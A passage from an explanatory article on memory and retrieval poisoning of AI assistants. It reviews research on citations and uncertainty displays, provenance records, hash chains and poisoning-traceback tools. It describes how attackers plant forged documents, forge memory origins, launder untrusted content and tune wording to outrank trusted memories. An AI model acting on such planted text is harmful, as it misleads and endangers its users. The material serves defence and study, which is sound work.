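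Deleting the right entry can be difficult. Clearing old ChatGPT conversations leaves the saved memories in place, and copies of a false note may survive after the original is gone. At the end of the runs without a defense, Motwani withdrew every planted document, but 67% to 93% of the false items the agents had saved were still in memory. The agents' notes didn't record which document each item had come from. When the notes did record this, no false items remained, though Motwani didn't measure how many true memories disappeared with them.

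Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation and give references. This might reveal a crude instruction to favor one company, but probably not a false fact. Microsoft also suggests deleting memories that users don't remember creating. This rule is useful when users dictate the notes themselves, but much less useful when the assistant writes most of them in the background.

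The tenant would probably overlook the entry "User's heating engineer: 555-0124", because she has a heating engineer and once asked the assistant to save the engineer's number.

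## What showing sources does to trust and error detection

If the assistant had put a link to the November email beside the heating engineer's number, the tenant could have checked the email. In experiments, links and citations seem to make people slightly more trusting even when nobody opens them, and to help some people reject a wrong answer when the source contradicts it. The November email would not contradict the false number, because the assistant got the number from it.

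### Two ways a source could work

One hypothesis is that sources help people catch errors. Suppose a landlord's AI assistant answers that the bicycle shed locks at 8 p.m. and links to the welcome pack, which lists 10 p.m. A tenant who opens the link can see the mistake. If sources mainly work this way, people who have them should accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones, and those who open the links should make the fewest mistakes.

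The other hypothesis is that people see a link, assume the answer is supported, and trust it more without reading the source. If so, trust should rise about equally for right and wrong answers, and a link to an irrelevant page should raise it nearly as much as a link to a good one.

Both hypotheses could be partly true. A rise in trust doesn't by itself support the badge hypothesis, because an answer with a good source usually deserves more trust. It is more useful to compare how much people trust right and wrong answers, and answers with good and bad sources.

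### Trusting citations without opening them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the answer. For some of those who saw citations, the numbers linked to pages that Google had found for that answer. For the rest, the researchers picked citations at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

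Trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other personal details, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. By these estimates, trust was only about an eighth of a point higher with random citations than with none. That difference could easily be chance, though the researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

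The design supports the badge hypothesis better than that comparison does. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone hovered over it and saw the web address. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), so most of the rise in trust must have come from people who couldn't tell whether the citations were relevant. To produce the whole gap in trust between random and relevant citations, the few answers that people checked would have needed much lower ratings than they got, so some of the gap was probably a chance difference between the groups.

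#### Why checking goes with lower trust

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a "decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but the result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Participants chose which answers to check, and people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look.

Ding and colleagues expected doubt to come before checking, because they theorize that people monitor something less closely when they trust it. A difficult question could also cause both the doubt and the checking. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign who checks. The closest evidence in this experiment is that people who looked at a random citation did not rate the chatbot's next few answers noticeably lower.

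#### Broken and irrelevant links

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults rate nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone read the same wording, but only some saw links. The trust ratings combined five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, on a seven-point scale. Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a very small effect, though unlikely to be chance with so many people.

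For some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be chance. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 0.05, which would have cancelled only about half of the trust gained by including links.

This was a fairly mild test, however, because the other links still worked and the answer was no less accurate than before. Someone who found the bad link could reasonably have kept trusting the answer. Few people seem to have looked closely anyway, since those with links spent on average only about six seconds longer on each answer than those without.

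### Rejecting wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people adopted an answer, which is better evidence of whether they catch errors than a trust rating is. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to run their own searches.

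The table gives the share of people whose final answer matched Theta's:

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as expected if links help people catch errors. Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Many assistants now give explanations and links together. When people saw both, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as they did without either.

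When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Calculated from group rates, as for the altered word lists, d′ was about −0.3. Adding links raised it to about 0.15, a clear improvement but still close to zero, the value for people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

People opened at least one link for about a quarter of the answers that had them, and did so about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the links closed and 20% for those who had no links. Even among people who opened a link, 63% of the final answers in these cases were wrong. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain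 the whole difference in rejection rates.

The links could help because the linked pages were more accurate than Theta's answers. Kim and colleagues had asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, to justify each wrong answer, and the pages it cited were still mostly accurate. Forty-five participants commented that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages.

The experiment also shows signs of the badge effect. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, fell from 65% to 47%. Some of the added confidence was justified because more people were right with links, but 68% of those who saw links were still wrong.

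#### Search results beside the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested what happens when people can see other information without opening a link. Each of 560 people rated the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Three were true, three had minor errors and three had major ones. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

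| Group | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Seeing search results lowered people's ratings of false answers by about 0.3 points and left their ratings of true ones unchanged, so people became better at telling the two apart rather than more distrustful in general. Running a search lowered the ratings of false answers by about as much and also raised the ratings of true ones. People still rated answers with minor errors above 3 out of 5, so they probably missed many errors.

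The search results came from looking up the question, not from whatever the AI had used to write its answer, so they were closer to a second opinion than to a citation. About 91% of them included a correct answer. Participants who had search results rated the AI lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for those without them. A company that wants people to like its assistant may therefore have some reason not to show information that exposes its mistakes.

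### Marking answers that may be wrong

An assistant can also mark how certain it is. Li and Aral highlighted some statements in orange to show that Google had found conflicting information or nothing relevant, and sometimes highlighted others in green to show that it had found support. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links had raised it. The experiment can't show whether people became better at spotting errors, because it measured trust in each answer as a whole. But the researchers had used orange for claims they knew to be disputed, so some loss of trust was probably appropriate.

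In one experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used an AI search tool to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The first two comparisons were easy for the tool, but its first reply on the third was often wrong. On that comparison, only 26% of people chose the right car when the reply was in plain text. The share was 53% when the tool marked doubtful numbers in red, and 58% when it also marked high-confidence numbers in green.

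The tool chose colors based on the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes, marking a number red if its probability was 50% or less. The colors prompted people to ask again. Among those who began the third comparison by asking about both cars at once, 15 of the 31 who saw colors sent a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text.

Asking again worked because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first question in the third comparison. Asking again would help much less with a forged phone number, since the assistant would probably reread the same note or email. The colors might not help either, because a model copying digits from a passage usually gives each one a high probability, so the forged number could easily appear in green.

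#### Finer displays of uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed uncertainty markings help people check the answers that need checking. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half the answers were wrong. Everyone could open links in the answer or use a search panel beside it. One group saw no uncertainty markings. The other groups saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

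When people saw a score for each step, they opened links on 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the correct ones, and ran web searches on 34% and 16%. A good warning should make people check wrong answers more often than correct ones, as this display did. No other display produced this difference in link opening, although people who saw a single score reported more web searches when the AI was wrong (51% against 40%).

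However, people who saw a score for each step checked less overall. They searched the web for about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no markings, and they opened fewer links. They may have treated the detailed display as a substitute for checking. The exact click rates are uncertain, because the paper also gives an overall rate of 32% for this display, which can't be the average of 20% and 12%.

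None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate, and each group was right between 62% and 66% of the time. Shading individual words made people more likely to agree with the AI (73%, against 67% with no markings), but there was no sign that the extra agreement was limited to correct answers.

#### First impressions

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers had a confidence label or percentage, some had information about sources, and some had neither. These indicators had small effects on how people first judged the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot,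 but the results do not make the indicators look very effective.

People let the facts override a label, which is encouraging. But the tenant has to decide whether to dial the number before anyone tells her whether it is right, so the first impression matters more in her case.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so they didn't need to. Another took a high score to mean that the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said", which could be true even of an answer copied from a forged notice.

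### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they appear to, partly because they measured different things. Ding's team and Li and Aral measured how much people trusted answers, but didn't compare answers known to be right with answers known to be wrong. Their results can support the badge hypothesis, but can't show whether sources help people catch errors. Kim's, Nahar's and Spatharioti's teams all used answers the researchers knew were wrong. In Kim's experiment, links made people both more confident and more accurate, so measuring only confidence would have missed the gain in accuracy.

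People are also more likely to change their minds when a source gives a clear answer that they can find quickly. A page with two population figures settles the question about Brazil, but no single page settles whether gun control reduces crime.

The most important difference is probably whether people could see a contradiction. Ding's random citations were hidden behind small numbers, while Nahar's search results were next to the answer. Kim's team found a similar pattern within Theta's explanations. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil and then gave figures that put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one.

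This suggests a simple way to estimate how often a source exposes a wrong answer:

P(error caught) = P(source read) × P(source contradicts the answer) × P(reader notices and acts)

Suppose people read the source for 25% of wrong answers, the source contradicts the answer in 90% of those cases, and readers notice and act on 40% of the contradictions. They would catch 9% of the errors. If putting the relevant passage beside the answer led people to read it for 80% of wrong answers, as it might, they would catch about 29% of the errors, assuming the other two rates stayed the same.

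When the source is a planted document, such as the forged notice, checking an answer against it will not reveal the error, because the answer repeats what the document says. Reading the source more often or more carefully does not change this.

### When the source agrees with a false answer

In the experiments that gave people wrong answers, the other information they could find was mostly sound. With retrieval poisoning, however, the assistant correctly reports what its source says, but the source is false. In the data-void experiment, for example, anyone who followed a chatbot's citation to a planted page would have found the invented claim there.

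How much should it reassure someone that a source matches the assistant's answer? Suppose the tenant gets a phone number from the landlord's question box, with a link to a notice. Before opening the notice, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the number is right, an 8% chance that the assistant misread a correct notice, and a 2% chance that the notice is forged (these percentages are only illustrative). She opens it and finds the same number.

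| Possibility | Before opening the notice | After finding the same number |
|---|---|---|
| The number is right | 90% | 97.8% |
| The assistant misread a correct notice | 8% | 0% |
| The notice is a forgery | 2% | 2.2% |

She is right to be more confident, because she has ruled out a misreading. But the chance of a forgery has risen slightly, because there are fewer other possibilities left. If a misread number would waste $50 of her time and a forged one could cost her $5,000, her average loss before she opened the notice was $4 from misreading and $100 from forgery, and opening it removed only the $4.

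The danger is that she will feel safe from both. The experiments give some reason to expect this, since people became more confident when they had links, including many who were wrong. But seeing a link is different from reading a page that agrees with the answer, and none of these experiments measured the effect of a page written to support a false answer.

Searching online to evaluate misinformation "can increase its perceived veracity", according to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Aslett and colleagues, which Nahar and colleagues cite. Nahar and colleagues also cite Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues (2022), who found that people with misleading search results sometimes make worse decisions than if they had not searched. Both papers suggest that the benefit of reading a source depends on how reliable it is, but they concern ordinary web searches, and neither involved a document that someone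 had planted to change an assistant's answer.

A direct test would give everyone the same wrong answer, with no source for one group, a page that contradicts the answer for another, and a page written to support it for a third. Researchers would choose at random who must open the page, so that the results don't just reflect careful people choosing to check. If more people accepted the answer after reading the supporting page than with no source, that would be evidence that checking can make a planted falsehood more convincing. The test should also record whether people check other sources afterward, because the greatest harm may come from ending the search too soon.

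This gap will probably matter more as AI models improve. A model that seldom misreads its sources will make fewer of the mistakes a link can expose, so a larger share of its remaining wrong answers will come from errors in the sources.

Assistants could partly make up for this by also showing information they did not use to write the answer, as Nahar's team did by putting separate search results beside their answers. The phone number on the heating firm's website would be a better check on the tenant's note about the engineer than the email that changed it. This would help little with the bicycle shed, because its closing time is probably written down only in the landlord's folder.

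## What a record of origin can prove, and whether assistants should show it

When a fact has only one source, as the bicycle shed's closing time does, the history of that source may be the best evidence available. A good record shows where an entry came from, who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. It can't show that the entry is true, and an assistant that displays the record carelessly could make a false entry look more reliable than it is.

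### What the record should hold

Researchers who design memory for AI agents propose broadly similar records. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores four items with each memory: the agent that created it, the kind of connection it came through, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and a dated list of later changes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) records when each memory was written and which of four origins it had: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds a link to the user's request and the software tool that produced the entry.

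For the tenant's false phone number, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Current text | User's heating engineer: 555-0124 |
| Source | Email with the subject "Our new number" |
| Author | An address the user has never written to |
| Time of writing | November 14 |
| Route of entry | The assistant read it while summarizing email |
| Earlier version | 555-0142, which the user dictated on March 3 |
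| Used in this answer | Yes |

The text and the date look normal. The earlier version is the most useful field because it shows that an email replaced a number she herself had provided, and it preserves the old number, which she can call. The route of entry also helps, since she might otherwise think she was reading her own words. The author's address helps only if she knows the firm's real one.

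If the engineer really had changed numbers, the record would look almost the same. It can show her that this entry is worth checking, but she still has to check it.

The software also has to fill in the fields correctly. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote a command to delete the user's files and disguised it as a maintenance rule. The agent mistook it for a user preference and saved it, and only tracing the entry back revealed that it came from outside. The "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier could cause a similar mistake, because a simple record would list the user as the origin of a company's request.

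An assistant can also lose the origin of information when it rewrites it, which Louck calls laundering. For example, the assistant's note about the tenant's January call might list a conversation with her as its origin and omit the November email. Louck's remedy is to give every new note the least trusted origin among its sources. The assistant may then act on outside information only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that particular action.

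In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defenses but never against Louck's defense. That result depends on the software labeling each origin correctly at the start. The rule covers actions such as payments, but not ordinary answers, so an assistant that followed it could still give the tenant the false phone number, along with its origin, and she could call it.

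A system could also rank memories by origin, but an outside origin doesn't make a fact wrong. In *Utility Under Attack*, planted memories made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. A heavy penalty on outside sources raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most outside material was harmless. But when the facts needed for the answers came from outside, the penalty excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4%.

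### Hashes, chains and signatures

A record of origin is also text that someone could alter. Software can make alterations visible by calculating a hash, a short code that depends on every character of a text. If anyone changes the text, recalculating the hash gives a different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from both the entry and the hash of the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. A related design now supports Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

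Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain works. In this version, each entry's hash is 3 times the previous hash plus the last four digits of the phone number in that entry. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 0142 to 0124 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rent is due on day 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Heating engineer: 555-0142 | 3 × 5 + 142 = 157 | 3 × 5 + 124 = 139 |
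| 3. Bicycle shed closes at 10 | 3 × 157 + 10 = 481 | 3 × 139 + 10 = 427 |

Suppose an intruder changes only the phone number. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 139, but the stored hash is still 157. If the intruder replaces 157 with 139, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose stored hash of 481 should now be 427. The intruder can correct that too, and then the whole chain looks sound. Only someone who kept the old final hash, 481, somewhere else can tell that the chain has changed.

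The toy calculation is easy to cheat. The intruder could change the shed's closing time from 10 to 64 and get 481 again. With a real hash function, finding another text that gives the same code is practically impossible.

Keeping the final hash elsewhere is therefore essential. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed DNA, acknowledges that an administrator could rewrite its log and recalculate every hash. An administrator could also delete the latest entries, because the shortened chain would still be valid. To catch this, someone outside must keep the number of entries as well as the final hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a related criticism of Amazon's CloudTrail, whose integrity checks require users to trust Amazon, which is a problem when the company running the log is a party to the dispute.

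A digital signature links a text to the private key used to sign it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes signing every memory with its writer's key and keeping the hashes in a log that only accepts additions. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but that person could have stolen the key.

### Unchanged, signed and false

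These methods can support two claims about the tenant's false entry, but not the claim she cares about:

| Claim | How to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the entry since the assistant signed it | Recalculate the hash | Pass |
| The assistant wrote the entry | Check the signature | Pass |
| The number belongs to the heating engineer | Compare it with an old invoice | Fail |

The entry passes the first two tests because nobody broke into the store, and the assistant saved and signed the number in the usual way. Requiring a signed email wouldn't solve the problem, because the fraudster could sign it with their own key, and the signature would then be good evidence only that the fraudster wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) accordingly claims only that a published hash can prove a record existed and has not changed.

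Signatures make origins harder to forge, which matters if a system uses origins to decide what to save. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a check on origins kept attack success at zero with up to fifteen planted entries. When the attacker forged the origin, success rose to 30% with fifteen entries. In an unprotected store, four entries were enough for 75% success.

Content Credentials apply similar methods to published media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, developed them as an open standard for checking the origins and history of images, videos, audio and documents. The standard builds on existing technology such as X.509 certificates, which websites also use to identify themselves (C2PA, 2025). If the heating firm attached a credential to a PDF listing its phone number, the tenant could check that the firm had signed the file and that nobody had altered it since.

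She could learn very little from a missing credential, because C2PA describes adoption as opt-in and a small heating firm may never have heard of the standard. A misleading document could also have a valid credential. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) recommends combining credentials with tools that help journalists detect fakes.

### Why a citation may not name the source of an answer

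The hardest field to fill in is "Used in this answer", because software can easily log which passages a language model received, but not which ones affected its reply. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records kept by AI agents, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that influenced it. For example, a false memory can cause an agent to act, even though it isn't a good reason for the action.

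A model's citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that states this. The citation is correct, but the model may have drawn the answer from its training and then attached a page that matched. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the page both supports the answer and helped to cause it.

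They tested this with Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation. After it had answered a question, they copied a few words from its answer into another passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had previously left uncited. In the abstract, they report this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure comes from altered passages and doesn't show how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

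Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there. Across three collections based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% in a collection of other web pages.

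Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked. When they put the copied words into a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, because they had chosen passages the answer already cited. The high rate alone therefore isn't strong evidence of unfaithful citations.

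Even the 9% to 15% is open to interpretation. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan did not examine the cases by hand to check. They did find that three search agents trained to give correct answers cited no more faithfully than the model they came from, and one did slightly worse.

A citation to the wrong source can mislead someone trying to remove a planted text. Suppose the question box answers 8 p.m. because of the forged notice about the bicycle shed, but cites a laundry notice that mentions the same time. If the landlord deletes only the laundry notice, the box will still give the false answer.

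Many citations do not even support the answer. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists reviewed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one (DW, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20% (EBU, 2025). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

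An earlier BBC study had found significant problems in more than half of answers, so the assistants had improved a little. A companion guide from the BBC/EBU project lists sourcing errors, including invented links and credit given to the wrong publisher. The EBU published its figures in October 2025, and all four companies have changed their models since, so current error rates may be quite different.

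*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a research agent small enough to run on a personal device. The agent's sources supported 45% of the claims that cited them, and 58% when the model saw more of each source. Larger models may well do better.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Investigators can test each text for its effect on the answer instead of relying on citations. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It fetches the five texts that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages the reported answer. It removes any that do, fetches replacements, and continues until five texts pass. In tests with three attacks on three large collections, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly.

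RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that mislead the model doing the judging. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted texts in one collection and 87% in another. The researchers, several of whom had also built RAGForensics, proposed a replacement called RAGOrigin. RAGOrigin scores each text on how well it matches the question and how likely it makes the wrong answer, then separates the high-scoring texts from the low-scoring ones.

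In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of legitimate texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. Each investigation took about two seconds on a powerful server and cost less than a tenth of a cent, so a company could afford to investigate every report.

Both systems assume that people report mistakes honestly. RAGForensics tells its judging model to ignore whether the reported answer is correct. If the neighbor reported the bicycle shed's true closing time as an error, the system would probably flag the welcome pack for removal. The landlord should therefore look at a flagged document before deleting it. A record of origin would help by showing that the welcome pack came from the landlord's own office.

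*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful behavior to an agent's saved memories. It replays the failed task several times, leaving out one memory each time, to see whether the result improves. It also looks for memories that contradict others on the same subject. With GPT-4o, removing the suspicious memories cut the attack success rate from 70% to 0% on question answering and from 83.3% to 0% on a reasoning task. With a DeepSeek model, 10% of the question-answering attacks still worked after the removal. Deleting the same number of memories at random barely helped.

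In these tests, planted entries made up 15% to 20% of the agent's memory, but the tenant may have one false entry among hundreds. Also, if her November and January notes both contain the false number, removing either one alone may not change the answer. Searching for contradictions might not help, since two notes agree on the false number and at most one still has the true one.

Replaying tasks and comparing memories also takes computing time. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) says continuous auditing takes too much computing and proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories instead. But it warns that false memories can be so mixed up with useful ones that removing them does damage.

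### The case for showing the record

Outsiders can't check an assistant's account of events if only the company holds the record. Suppose the tenant loses $5,000 to the fraudster, and the company insists she dictated the false number herself. If the company had sent the final hash of its log to her or to an independent body each month, an auditor could check whether anyone had rewritten the November entry since. The hash wouldn't prove that the company recorded the origin correctly, but it would stop the company from altering the entry after the complaint without being detected.

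A visible record also helps with repairs. Once the tenant knows the email was false, she can search for everything the assistant learned from it, including the January note. *SuperLocalMemory* supports a similar search for every memory that a particular agent wrote. In Motwani's office simulation, described earlier, the false items disappeared with their source documents only when the notes recorded where each item came from.

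Showing the record also makes it more likely that one of the many people who use a shared collection will warn the rest. Suppose 2% of tenants who receive a false answer from the landlord's question box look at the record, notice the forgery and report it. If they act independently, the first report will come, on average, from the 50th tenant to receive the answer. If the landlord then removes the notice, this protects later tenants, but not the 49 who received the answer earlier. If hiding the record cut the share to 0.2%, the first report would come, on average, from the 500th tenant.

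### The case against

Most people would probably ignore a detailed record, as they ignore most links, and some might trust an answer more because it had one. The label "Signature valid" beside the phone number 555-0124 would be accurate but dangerously misleading, because it could suggest that someone had checked the number. "From an email; you have not confirmed it" would be better because it describes the origin without suggesting that.

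#### Privacy and deletion

A record of origin can reveal private information about other people. If the landlord's system shows who supplied each document, it may identify a tenant who complained about a neighbor. This concern is much weaker for the tenant's own notes, because she can already read the email that the number came from. A shared system could show that a document came from outside the landlord's office without naming who supplied it.

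Permanent logs also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. *MemLineage* keeps hashes in its log and marks deleted entries, so in principle the text can be deleted while the log stays intact. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping sensitive records off any public blockchain and publishing only their hashes.

A plain hash may not hide a short fact. Someone who knows that the engineer's number begins with 555 could calculate the hash for all 10,000 possible endings and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long, secret random value to the text before hashing it.

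#### Help for attackers

Attackers could use a detailed record to improve their forgeries. Under the default settings in *Utility Under Attack*, a trusted memory outranked an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity was below 0.175. The planted memories gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the question's wording. An attacker who could see such scores would know how closely to imitate that wording.

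A sender and a date reveal much less to an attacker than ranking scores do. Some defenses also work even when the attacker understands them. Louck's tests included attackers who knew the rule and wrote messages falsely claiming that trusted sources had confirmed them. These attacks failed because the rule depends on where a message came from, not what it claims. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to hide ranking scores, but not to hide origins from users.

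### What to show, and when

An assistant can keep a full record without always displaying it. The main options solve different problems:

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full record beside every answer | People don't think to look for the origin | Clutter that most people learn to ignore |
| Record on request | People have a doubt but no means of following it up | No help when a false answer looks normal |
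| Alert after a change or conflict | People have forgotten the earlier entry | Interruptions from honest changes |
| Automatic checks and a log for auditors | Intruders or companies alter stored entries | Paying for auditors, and no protection from entries that were false when saved |

The tenant would benefit most from an alert, because it could give her the number she has forgotten. When she asks for the engineer's number in January, the assistant could add: "An email changed this number in November. It was 555-0142 before." In the altered-list experiments, many people missed a second false word even after a notice about the first. This alert would be more useful than that notice because it would point to the change that affects her now and show the original number. It would also be more useful in January than in November, when she had no reason to think about her heating.

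People would stop noticing alerts if there were too many. Suppose an assistant revises 60 notes in a year and one revision is malicious. If it sends an alert for each one, 59 of the 60 alerts will concern legitimate changes. If it sends alerts only when an outside document changes a phone number or payment detail, there might be five in a year, including one for the malicious revision. The tenant is far more likely to read five alerts than 60. She wouldn't be alerted to a false closing time for the bicycle shed, but that mistake would do her much less harm.

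An alert about changes can't help if the entry was false from the start. If the assistant had first learned the engineer's number from the fraudster's email, it would have no earlier version to show and perhaps nothing in its notes to contradict the number. For phone numbers and payment details, the assistant could therefore briefly show where the entry came from even when nothing has changed, and provide the rest of the record on request.

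Automatic checks can run on every entry without interrupting anyone, so they are well suited to finding altered records. Someone outside the company still needs to hold the final hashes and investigate mismatches. Companies would have little experience to draw on. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few reported protecting records against tampering. They also found no benchmark that tests the whole path from a source to the final answer.
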